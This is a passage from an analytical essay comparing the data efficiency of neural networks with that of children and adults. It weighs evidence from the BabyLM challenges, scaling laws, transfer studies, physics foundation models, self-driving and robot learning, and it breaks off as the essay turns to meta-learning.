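ELC-BERT's overall lead over Llama 2 comes from MSGS, which counts for a fifth of the total, and without it Llama 2 would be slightly ahead. The GLUE comparison also favoured ELC-BERT, which received extra training on each task while Llama 2 was only given examples in its input. The grammar result is more convincing. The best entry came within about 3 percentage points of human performance on BLiMP, and Warstadt and colleagues argue that this reflects real grammatical knowledge, because linguists designed sentence pairs like BLiMP's to reveal it. A network can evidently learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

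However, a model needs to read the words many more times than a child does. Charpentier and Samuel trained on the 100 million words more than 450 times over, or at least 45 billion words in total, and on the 10 million words more than 2,000 times over. In 2024 the organisers again found that models trained with more computing tended to score higher. From 2025 they limited entries to the equivalent of ten passes through the data, reasoning that children may replay memories but probably don't replay each one hundreds of times.

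*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results under the new limit. In the 100-million-word contest, no new entry beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winning design, which the organisers had retrained under the same rules. GPT-BERT scored 63.0 on the language tasks, and the best new entry scored 58.4. In the 10-million-word contest, a new method won by 58.3 to 57.3. Its model learned by filling in blanks, as other BERT models do, but the training increasingly blanked out the words the model predicted least accurately.

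Over the three editions, changes to a network's design or to its training task did best. Curricula, which present easy material before hard, were the most popular idea but did badly. In 2023, 13 of the 31 teams tried one. They ordered sentences by length, word rarity or grammatical complexity, or enlarged the vocabulary gradually, and most found no consistent improvement. One team tested a wide range of curricula against careful controls and found none that helped consistently. Curricula were again the most popular approach in 2025 but did not produce the best models. So the order in which children encounter language probably doesn't explain much of their advantage, at least if a curriculum has to work through gradient descent on text.

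Training on pictures has not helped either. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the models entrants trained on images and captions beat the organisers' own, and gives this as a reason for ending the contest for such models. This is weak evidence against the importance of sight, because there were few entries and the organisers supplied the images in a processed form that may have held the models back.

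The small models did worse in other respects. In 2025 their scores on EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge about objects and people, stayed below about 60%, where guessing gets 50%. One paper at the workshop found that models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, such as staying relevant. Charpentier and colleagues had also hoped to test models by putting a few examples in the input, which a 12-year-old can easily learn from, but gave up because models trained on so little text did not reliably develop this ability. They cite evidence that the circuits involved develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

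100 million words is enough text for a network to learn grammar, but not to learn much about how the world works or to become an inner learner. Shah's single general system would need to do the last two, so the contest has closed the part of the gap between networks and children that matters least to his argument.

The 2026 edition adds Dutch and Chinese and holds its workshop in late October. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the leading English score on BLiMP was 80.75% on 6 May, early in the contest. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the current tests. These now also compare a model's difficulty with each word to people's reading times, and the order in which it learns words to the order in which children learn them. In July the organisers of a separate contest published *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026). The overall winner had added 6.76 million words of facts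 to its training text of about 93 million words. Perhaps a small collection of text can teach more about the world if someone chooses it for that purpose, but we can't tell from one winning entry how much the facts contributed.

### How much data a bigger network would save

Larger networks learn more from the same amount of text, and the brain is very large. It has an estimated 100 to 150 trillion connections, or synapses. Patel assumes that leading models have about 5 trillion weights, while the LessWrong essay uses a rumoured 10 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a weight, the brain is 15 to 20 times larger than either, which might explain some of its efficiency.

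A scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) makes it possible to estimate how much:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token of new text. N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is never perfectly predictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra error from having too few weights, and B/Dᵇ the extra error from having too little data. A and B set the size of these errors, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E, A, B, a and b by training several hundred models of different sizes.

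Patel claims that even a network of unlimited size would need only about ten times less data to reach the same loss. He starts from a model that makes the best use of its computing budget. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer can make the network 1% larger and use 1% less data for the same money. The larger network lowers the loss by about 1% of aA/Nᵃ, and the missing data raises it by about 1% of bB/Dᵇ. At the best split, neither change is worth making, so the two are equal:

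aA/Nᵃ = bB/Dᵇ

The error from limited size is therefore b/a times the error from limited data, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ. With unlimited weights, the first error disappears. The network can then reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, for which

B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ, and so D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28, which gives a saving of 8.5 times. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in that estimate and corrected the exponents to about 0.348 and 0.366, which gives 7.1 times. Patel's "about ten" is therefore slightly too high. A network 15 times larger, rather than infinitely large, would give a saving of about four times.

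The derivation is sound, but it assumes a model with the best split between size and data. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text, because a small model is cheaper to run. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, most of the avoidable error comes from the model's limited size. With the corrected constants, a network of unlimited size could match it using about 90 billion tokens, about 170 times fewer. Those 90 billion tokens are still 450 times as many as Patel's young adult has encountered.

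The same formula implies that a network with 150 trillion weights, trained on 200 million tokens, would predict text about as well as an efficiently trained model with 54 million weights and 1.4 billion tokens. Such a model is tiny by current standards. Either people learn from text in a way the formula doesn't describe, or the formula fails at such sizes.

It may well fail. The largest models behind it had about 16 billion weights, while the brain has nearly 10,000 times as many synapses. The smallest amount of text was about 5 billion tokens, 25 times what a young adult has encountered. The models also saw most of their text only once, whereas anyone training an enormous network on very little text would go over it repeatedly. Synapses are only loosely comparable to weights, too. In one study, an artificial network needed five to eight layers to imitate a single detailed simulated neuron,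 though much of what that neuron does may be irrelevant to thinking.

Readers of Patel's essay raised a different objection: the law predicts loss, not ability. People are worse than language models at guessing the next token, so they never reach the level of loss for which Patel calculates how much data a model needs. Another reader suggested that ability may rise suddenly once loss falls below some threshold, so a modest improvement in loss could make a model learn much faster. Neither offered evidence about the size of the effect. The first objection still weakens the comparison, because a person who predicts text badly may understand it well.

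### Getting more out of the same text

Companies have had little reason to use less text, because the web provided plenty of it and, for the same compute, training on new text usually improved a model more than further training on old text. The constants in the scaling law apply to this way of training. Researchers who treat text as scarce have trained models that learn more from the same amount.

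The simplest method is to repeat the data. Muennighoff and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. The benefit of further passes fades.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim and colleagues studied training with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing. Large networks that repeat a small amount of text tend to memorise it, so they used stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights. Loss then kept falling as the networks grew, and it fell further when they trained several networks independently and combined their predictions. From the trend, they estimated the loss this recipe would approach with 200 million tokens, which happens to be the amount of language in Patel's estimate. Their ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much data to match it. A single network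 one-eighth the size of the whole group, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit of combining networks. On mathematical text, starting from a pretrained model, their methods needed 17.5 times less data than ordinary further training.

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, by Yang and colleagues (2025), gets extra text out of the connections between documents. Ordinary training treats each document separately, even when two of them explain the same idea. Yang and colleagues proceeded as follows:

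1. They searched a collection of text for pairs of documents on similar subjects.
2. They trained a model to write the second document of a pair when given the first. To do this well, it has to work out what the first is about and then treat the subject from another angle.
3. They ran this model over the whole collection and added the documents it wrote to the training text.

Models of 3 and 6 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens that included generated text, did better than models trained on repeats of the original text alone. On questions testing knowledge, they got up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given. The model that wrote the new text learned only from the same collection, though a separate model trained on other data found the pairs.

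In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on data that contain no language. A cellular automaton is a grid whose cells change at each step according to the states of their neighbours. They generated many such grids, each with its own randomly chosen rule, discarded those that were too regular or too chaotic, and trained the network to predict what came next in each. Since every sequence followed a different rule, the network had to work out the rule from what it had seen so far. After 160 million tokens, they trained the network on ordinary text, mathematics or code. It learned 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a network that started from random weights, and its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was up to 6% lower. Starting instead with ten times as many tokens of web text helped less.

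Most of the benefit disappeared when Lee and colleagues reset the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones. The automata can't have taught the network any facts about the world, so it must have learned something closer to a method for finding a rule in a sequence and applying it. This is the best sign in the work on scarce text that better learning, as well as more knowledge, can reduce the data a network needs. But a factor of 1.6 is small compared with the gap between language models and people.

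Even a generous estimate of the combined savings from known methods doesn't close the gap. The largest saving from size was a factor of 170, for a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying it by the 5.17, the 1.6 and the full factor of 20 gives about 28,000, but that model had 75,000 times as many tokens as Patel's young adult. The true combined saving must be lower, because the 5.17 already includes the benefit of larger networks and the synthetic documents recovered only part of what the extra text would have given. However, a model that needed to know only what a young adult knows would not need 15 trillion tokens, and nobody has measured the gap at equal ability.

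### Evolution and the size of the genome

One could answer that evolution pretrained people too, over hundreds of millions of years. On this view, the trillions of tokens make up for a language model's lack of what a baby inherits.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of such training. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. (At two bits for each of its three billion letters, the genome would fit into about 750 megabytes, which strengthens his point.) Most of what a person knows must therefore be learned during their lifetime. Evolution more probably found good settings for learning, including what the brain tries to predict and what it finds rewarding. Patel takes this emphasis on goals from the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast.

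This is a good argument against inheriting a large store of facts, but a useful prior can be very small. In the card game of the first section, each bit of prior knowledge halves the number of rules left to consider, and 750 megabytes is 6 billion bits. The built-in assumptions of EMPA, the agent that learned simple video games almost as fast as people, fit into a short description of objects, contact and goals. Many image-recognition networks, like the curiosity-driven agent in the previous section, have a built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing everywhere in a picture, which takes only a few lines of code.

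In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) uses that example to show how much deep learning depends on structure it did not learn. He argues that deep learning's success defeats an old case for innate knowledge, which held that no general learning mechanism could produce human abilities. That success doesn't show that people lack innate structure. Developmental psychologists have found signs of it in how infants deal with number, space and other people's actions, and Rothschild regards how much people have as an open question.

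The size of the genome mildly favours Shah's view that babies are good learners, since it leaves little room for detailed inherited knowledge. But a good learner that starts with a few well-chosen assumptions still differs from one that starts with none, and we can't infer from the genome's size how much data those assumptions save.

### Four readings of the gap

Byrnes concludes that the brain uses a much better learning algorithm than any now known. He guesses that once somebody finds it, a single gaming graphics card will be enough to train a general AI from scratch and run it at human speed. He bases this guess mainly on his estimate of how much computing the brain does, and only secondarily on the brain's sample efficiency.

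Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that current methods lack something fundamental, but infers that general AI is far off because nobody knows what the missing element is. Bouchard's and Byrnes's views of the present are compatible, as Byrnes remarked, but they disagree about how soon someone will find the missing idea, which can't be predicted from token counts.

The LessWrong essay argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. People bring priors and years of sensory experience, their brains are larger than any current network, and developers have not yet combined known methods such as world models, replay and synthetic data. Most of these methods save data by using more computing, so the essay predicts that training a general AI will take at least a thousand times more computing than the best consumer graphics card could supply. The work on scarce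 text fits this pattern, since repetition, groups of networks and synthetic documents all require extra computing. The cellular automata are an exception because they saved both data and computing. None of this excludes an unknown algorithm that saves far more of both. The essay also overstates its case on language, since no one has shown that the known methods together can produce anything like a 12-year-old's understanding from a 12-year-old's experience.

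Patel holds that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether", so making current models larger can't produce human efficiency. That is the natural conclusion if the scaling law holds at the size of the brain and loss is the right measure, but both assumptions are doubtful. Byrnes accepts that a brain could in principle be like a 100-trillion-weight language model that owes its efficiency to its size. He rejects the idea because of how brains work, such as their ability to keep learning throughout life, rather than because of the scaling law.

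The essay's interpretation has the most experimental support of the four, but only for part of the gap. Patel's other argument is harder to answer with this interpretation. He says that even after pretraining, models need far more examples than an educated person to learn each new skill.

That argument also bears more directly on Shah's conclusion than the trillions of tokens do. A company pays for pretraining once and, as Patel notes, can spread the cost over billions of conversations. Pretraining is W in the first section's arithmetic, and Shah's single system also needs it only once. Even a 100,000-fold gap in W would make general AI expensive to train, but it wouldn't show that general AI needs a better learner inside the network. To show that, the gap would have to persist in t, the data needed for each new task.

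## New tasks after pretraining: what has to be learned again

Shah argues that a model trained on one task has to learn how the world works from that task's data alone. Pretraining should spare it much of this work. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much by training language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models started from random weights. Others first trained on 24 billion characters of English text and were then fine-tuned, or trained further, on the code.

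Hernandez and colleagues expressed the benefit as "effective data transferred". This is the amount of extra Python that a network of the same size, trained from scratch, would need to predict Python as well as the pretrained one. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, both in characters. N is the number of weights. For transfer from English to Python, k is about 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

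Take a network with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel:

300,000^0.18 ≈ 9.7 and 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 774

D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

Pretraining on English was therefore equivalent to training on about 475 times as much Python as the network received. Hernandez and colleagues put the ratio for this example at about 1,000, so the formula can be off by a factor of two for a single network.

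The English text contained too little Python to account for most of the benefit. To check this, the researchers added a known amount of Python, equal to 0.3% of the text. If the Python already in the text had explained the benefit, this addition would have roughly doubled the effective data, but the effective data rose by a factor of 4.5.

The ratio falls as task data increases, from 475 to about 72 with ten times as much Python. Very small networks trained on a great deal of Python did worse if they had been pretrained, apparently because further training did not easily change what they had already learned. Larger networks benefit more from pretraining. Having ten times as many weights raises D_T by a factor of 2.4, about as much as a hundredfold increase in Python does.

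These networks were small by current standards, and the study covered only one kind of transfer, but researchers still use its measure. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compares training schedules by their effective data, using a 150-million-weight network and 4 million tokens from the target subject. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a later formula for fine-tuning, with a term for the amount of task data a pretrained model has in effect already learned. In image recognition, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that performance depended most on the amount of pretraining data, then on model size, and comparatively little on the amount of fine-tuning data.

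### What pretraining cannot replace

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much task data a model would still need after unlimited pretraining. He took a language model with 2.8 billion weights at 15 points in its pretraining, fine-tuned it on small samples from five sources, and fitted this formula:

L = (A/p^α + G)/f^β + E

L is the prediction error on the new material, p the amount of pretraining and f the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the error that would remain with unlimited data of both kinds. As p grows, A/p^α approaches zero, but G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap, stays the same. With unlimited pretraining, the error above E is G/f^β, and only more fine-tuning data can reduce it.

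| Source of the new material | Transfer gap G | Avoidable error with unlimited pretraining and f = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia of an invented universe | 2.57 | 1.10 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.55 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The last column follows from Barnett's fitted values. The encyclopedia consists of biographies that another language model made up, so a model can't learn the facts in them from text about the real world, however much it trains on. With Barnett's value of β for this source, halving the avoidable error would take about 280 times as much of the encyclopedia. The cat's genome has a small gap because most of the sequence is unpredictable, which leaves little for a model to learn from any source.

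Barnett warns against drawing firm conclusions from one fairly small model. The emails had also been part of its pretraining, which probably made them easier. But we would expect this pattern if pretraining supplies what tasks have in common and leaves each task's own facts to be learned. For Shah's argument, this means that a single system can avoid most of the repeated learning but still needs some data, t, for each new task.

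### Planets without gravity

Pretraining can reduce the data a network needs for a new task even if the network has not learned how the world works. Python and English share names, comments and punctuation conventions, and a network pretrained on English could use these to predict Python without learning what a program does. A task that depends on the same underlying facts as the pretraining data, but looks nothing like that data, can show whether the network has learned more than these similarities.

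Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built such a test from planetary orbits. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a network with 109 million weights on this data, 20 billion tokens in all, to predict the next position. The network very accurately predicted orbits in solar systems it had never seen. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet would stay where it was.

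Kepler could also predict orbits, from their shapes. Newton's theory derives the orbits from masses, positions, velocities and a force, and it applies to many other problems. To find out whether the network had learned anything like Newton's theory, Vafa and colleagues used what they call an inductive bias probe:

1. They made up a quantity that depends in a simple way on the planet's true state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
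2. They fine-tuned the network on 100 examples of this quantity.
3. They looked at what it predicted for other orbits.
4. They repeated this with 100 such quantities and compared the results with those of a reference model that received the true state directly.

This network often made different predictions for orbits in similar states, and similar predictions for orbits in very different states. A network that had organised its knowledge around the true state would make related predictions for orbits in similar states.

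They then gave the network the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. In a larger test on 10,000 solar systems, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program produced a different formula for each of five samples, and none was close to the true law. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same program recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of a reference model that had access to the true state.

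Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a collection of heuristics for particular cases. The five formulas are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they all came from the same fine-tuned network, each fitted to a different random sample of its predictions. When the predictions are bad, a program that fits formulas to them may return a different formula for every sample. The experiment shows that the network had no usable law of gravity, but not that it had stored five wrong laws.

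They also gave three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, without saying that those ten values were forces. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training data, yet most of their predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models date from 2025 or earlier.

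The same researchers also trained networks to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Their results show that transfer can be large even when a network fails the probe. When asked which colour had more pieces on the board, a pretrained transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same design trained from scratch on this question. But pretraining did not improve results on the probe, which gave random labels to whole board positions. The pretrained network was about as likely as the untrained one to treat identical boards alike, and less likely to tell different boards apart.

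Other results in the paper suggest an explanation. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had pieces wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had learned as much about the board as they needed to predict moves. That is enough to estimate which colour is ahead, but not to recognise an exact position. A network with an incomplete picture of the world can therefore learn a new task from much less data, as long as the task doesn't depend on the missing parts.

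### A reply about how the network saw space

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit network's failure to the way its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own symbol. The network started training with no information about which intervals were next to each other, so it had to learn this from the data. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly done so, and circular orbits came out as fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the network couldn't learn a law that depends on them.

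They therefore trained new networks on coordinates given as ordinary numbers. Small errors now built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding noise to the past positions during training fixed this, because the networks learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. The new networks predicted orbits better than those that used symbols, but still did not favour Newton's account.

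The result depended on how many past positions a network received as input. A network given the last 100 positions represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, while the reverse was true of a network given only the last two. Two positions are enough for Newton's laws, since the next position follows from where the planet is and how it is moving. But the networks given more positions made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore did not favour forces, and the researchers had to restrict the input to get a network that represented them well.

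This reply explains part of the failure, but it doesn't show that the repaired networks would pass the original test. Liu and colleagues looked for quantities they could read off from a network's internal activity with a simple formula. Even if a quantity can be read off this way, the network may not use it on a new task, and they did not fine-tune their networks on new tasks. They also kept the strength of the sun's gravity fixed, so the networks never had to learn how force depends on mass.

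### Turbulence from three simulations

Results with larger physics models are more favourable. Walrus is a network pretrained on simulations of many physical systems, including fluids, exploding stars and sound waves. Mukhopadhyay, Nixon and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Transfer of a Physics Foundation Model from Simulation to Laboratory Turbulence*, tested it on the Rayleigh–Taylor instability, which occurs when a heavy fluid lies on top of a lighter one. The boundary breaks up into sinking spikes and rising bubbles, and the fluids mix chaotically. The pretraining data did not include this instability, and Walrus at first failed to predict it. After fine-tuning on three simulations, it reproduced the growth of the mixed layer and the way energy spreads across eddies of different sizes. A single simulation was enough for excellent results on the spread of energy.

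Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then tested Walrus on conditions outside its fine-tuning data. In laboratory experiments, the mixed layer grows about three times as fast as in idealised simulations, with a growth coefficient of 0.06 to 0.07 instead of 0.02 to 0.03. After fine-tuning Walrus on six two-dimensional samples from simulations, they gave it the first few frames of a real experiment. Its predictions for the early stage did not match the experiment, but its later growth coefficient was near 0.07. Walrus also correctly predicted slower growth when the fluid was layered in a way that resists mixing, which it had not trained on either.

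Each of the three simulations records the state of a whole volume of fluid over many time steps, so it contains far more measurements than a textbook example. Still, a network that had learned only the surface patterns of its fine-tuning simulations would have been unlikely to predict faster growth for the laboratory fluid. *Physics Steering* (2025) also found signs of shared knowledge inside Walrus. It compares the network's internal activity for two contrasting kinds of flow, then adds the difference to its activity during a prediction, which changes the predicted flow in an interpretable way. Some of these differences appeared to work across unrelated physical systems.

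This kind of success is not reliable, though. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five network designs under 25 sets of conditions and called their ability "highly conditional". That ability varied with the type of equation, the length of the prediction, the training mixture and how much the test data differed from the training data. Pretrained networks can evidently carry over some physical structure, but nobody can yet assume that a given network has learned the structure a new task requires.

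### The data for each added skill

Patel argues that the pretrained models now in commercial use still learn new skills very inefficiently. His evidence is that AI companies buy training data from specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers who write realistic securities filings and consultants who write market research. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. An educated person can learn another programming language with far fewer teachers.

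A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, but under GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the model attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times. Training then makes the more successful attempts more likely. The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds, which Patel says is why companies need so many expert examples first.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) gives an example from Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models. He reports that a single engineer spends a week on each environment to correct one failure observed in a leading model. If skills carried over easily, companies wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time.

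This evidence shows what companies buy, which may be far more than a model needs to become competent. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) models fine-tuning as a process in which the first examples reduce error quickly and later ones reduce it less and less. It cites earlier findings that a small number of examples can give decent results and that larger sets keep improving them. A company selling a tool for securities filings wants it to be reliable for every client, so much of its spending may go on the later, smaller gains. Patel doesn't say how many examples a model needed to match a newly trained person at any particular skill.

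Sometimes a model can do a new task without further training. A programmer can paste the manual for a new software library into a model's input and often get working code, because the library resembles thousands the model has already seen. In physics, *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (2025) reports a network that infers unfamiliar conditions at the edges of a fluid, and even new phenomena, from the frames in its input. Over long periods, though, its predictions are less accurate than a conventional simulation's.

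Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, let language models retrieve documents from standard pretraining collections while answering questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, this improved accuracy about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute. When a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights also spent more compute on reading the documents it retrieved, its score rose by 10 percentage points. Some apparent gaps in knowledge must therefore come from failing to absorb or recall the training text, and a model can fill them by reading the relevant documents.

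However, an exam mostly tests knowledge that somebody has written down. A model can learn from a manual which sections a securities filing must contain, but the manual is less useful for judging which of a company's problems investors need to hear about. People learn that kind of judgement from cases and corrections, and it is where Patel's argument is most convincing. Patel's argument is also most relevant to Shah's argument for these skills, because t is still large after a model has been pretrained and has read the instructions.

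### Twenty hours behind the wheel

Patel says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and others say 30. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 600 to 900 miles. People who compare teenagers with self-driving cars usually credit the companies with billions of miles. One billion miles is more than a million times the teenager's practice.

Most of the difference comes from leaving out the rest of the teenager's life. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours and has spent them learning how objects move, what a ball rolling into the road may mean and how adults behave when they are in a hurry. Driving a billion miles at 30 miles an hour takes about 33 million hours, roughly 350 times as long. Patel says the gap is still at least a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold when those 16 years count as training. At 30 miles an hour, that would require about 3 to 28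 billion miles, but he doesn't say what mileage he is assuming.

Mileage is also a poor measure of the experience a driving system learns from. A system may learn less from a thousand hours on an empty motorway than from one hour in a busy town, and companies drive many miles to test a system rather than train it. The teenager and the company also aim for different results. New drivers are allowed on the road while they are still much more likely to crash than experienced drivers, but a company that wants to remove the driver has to show that its cars can handle events so rare that most drivers never meet them.

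The car's computer also limits the size of the network, which has to fit into its memory and respond within a fraction of a second. The network therefore has to be much smaller than a leading language model. If the relation Hernandez and colleagues found for Python also held for driving, which nobody has shown, a network 1,000 times larger would get about 14 times as much effective data from pretraining. That would cut a 350-fold gap to about 25-fold. But a company could train a large network in a data centre and then train a small one to imitate it, so the size of the car's computer needn't determine how much real driving data the company has to collect.

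Byrnes takes the teenager's years before driving lessons into account when he claims that no known general learning algorithm could repeat the teenager's path. He argues that if such an algorithm existed, somebody would already have used it, because doing so would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He anticipated the objections that such a system would be too big for a car or too expensive to train, and rejected both. His opponent in the discussion thought size was a major obstacle and did not accept that this route would have been easier.

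The absence of such a system is real evidence, since the companies had money, time and a strong reason to look for a cheaper method. But it doesn't show whether a new algorithm is necessary or whether known methods could work with a much larger network and more varied experience. Shah's conclusion doesn't depend on which of these is right, but it does depend on whether companies can do without the teenager's way of learning. In driving, they have already made a lot of progress without it. Waymo runs driverless taxis, and once its system can drive, every car in the fleet can use it.

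### Teaching a robot by hand

The same approach has worked less well for robots. Patel notes that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not produced robots that can do complex, open-ended work. This comparison somewhat overstates how much faster the person learns, because the person already knows how to see, grasp and plan and only has to learn how the controls move the arm, while the robot's network has to learn all of these.

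Recording demonstrations on a robot is expensive, so Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *DexRoam*, tried to replace some of them with recordings of people. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset and a camera performs a task with their hands. Software then converts the movements to fit a robot with wheels, two arms and jointed fingers, and slows them to the robot's pace. Adding these recordings to the robot demonstrations when fine-tuning two pretrained models on five tasks raised average success from 29% to 56% with one model and from 32% to 57% with the other. With the human recordings, half as many robot demonstrations were enough to match the results of training on robot data alone.

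Experience from a different body carries over, but halving the number of robot demonstrations is modest compared with the 475-fold reduction in the Python example. Even this reduction took careful engineering, and performance fell considerably when Zhou and colleagues left out the adjustment for pace or the one that expresses movements relative to the robot's own position. With all the extra data, the robots still failed more than 40% of the time. It isn't yet clear that companies can make up for inefficient learning of physical skills by collecting more data.

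### One training run, billions of uses

Shah argues that because deep learning wastes data, separate training can't cover everything people do. Patel's point that one training run serves billions of conversations is a good reason to doubt this inference. A person who had to read every public program on the internet before writing good code would never be worth training, but a model has to do this only once.

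Suppose, with invented figures, that teaching a model one new skill costs $10 million in expert examples and computing. If people use the skill a billion times, the training costs one cent per use. Common office tasks are by definition done by many people, so a company could train a model on each task in turn and still make a profit, without needing a system that learns efficiently, let alone one that optimises internally. Deep learning might then take over a large part of the economy while t stayed thousands of times larger than it is for a person.

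By the same calculation, training for a rare task that only a thousand people ever need costs $10,000 per use, and a human specialist may well be cheaper. A rare task sometimes resembles common ones closely enough to need little extra training, as the turbulence simulations did for Walrus. But the studies of transfer can't show how much work is of this kind.

The company also has to pay for training again whenever the task changes. If the change is written down, as with a new tax rule, the model may only need to read the document. But much of what a worker has to keep up with is never written down, such as which supplier has become unreliable or what a particular client means by "urgent". Patel accepts that some jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems far from any training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is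 now.

Some tasks have no usable record. Reed observes that the internet is full of writing about negotiation, fundraising and war, but contains few step-by-step records of people doing these things. Code is an exception, since the text of a program is the work itself. In his example, the card game Dominion, the model Claude can write persuasive strategy advice but isn't very good at playing. He adds that greater sample efficiency doesn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist, and that companies will have to generate it by putting their models to work.

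Simulated practice can fill this gap only if someone can judge the results correctly. Reed cites a finding that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders had accepted on a well-known coding test. He also thinks some information can't be simulated at all, because it depends on how customers and competitors will react to something that hasn't happened yet.

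Shah's point about missing data applies fully only before the first attempt. Once a negotiator has handled two or three deals, a good learner can use them to do better on the next. A system that needs thousands of deals will never see enough of them at one company. For common and stable tasks, sample-inefficient training may be good enough, so his "cannot" is too strong. His claim is much more plausible for work where the useful information appears only on the job and in small amounts. A system doing such work has to improve from a handful of cases, and unless people retrain it after each one, it has to do so with fixed weights.

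## Networks that learn how to learn

A network can get better at a task while its weights stay fixed, because its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output, can also hold information. In a recurrent network, some activations carry over from one step to the next and act as a working memory. If each new input includes the result of the network's last action, this memory can hold a record of what has worked so far.

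Researchers train such a network in two loops. In the outer loop, gradient descent slowly adjusts the weights over thousands or millions of different tasks. In the inner loop, the network works on a single task and only its activations change. The researchers then clear its memory and give it another task. No fixed set of actions does well on every task, so the outer loop favours weights that let the network quickly identify its current task. This is called meta-learning, or learning to learn, and it produces an inner learner if it works. Researchers don't have to program the network to explore. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training scores the network on its total reward over several attempts, so using the first ones to learn about the task increases that total.

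Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, justified this approach with an argument close to the second step of Shah's. They blamed DQN's slow learning largely on the lack of a good prior, so each agent has to rebuild its knowledge of the world from scratch. They wanted slow training to produce a faster learning algorithm, rather than designing one by hand.

### Slot machines and frozen weights

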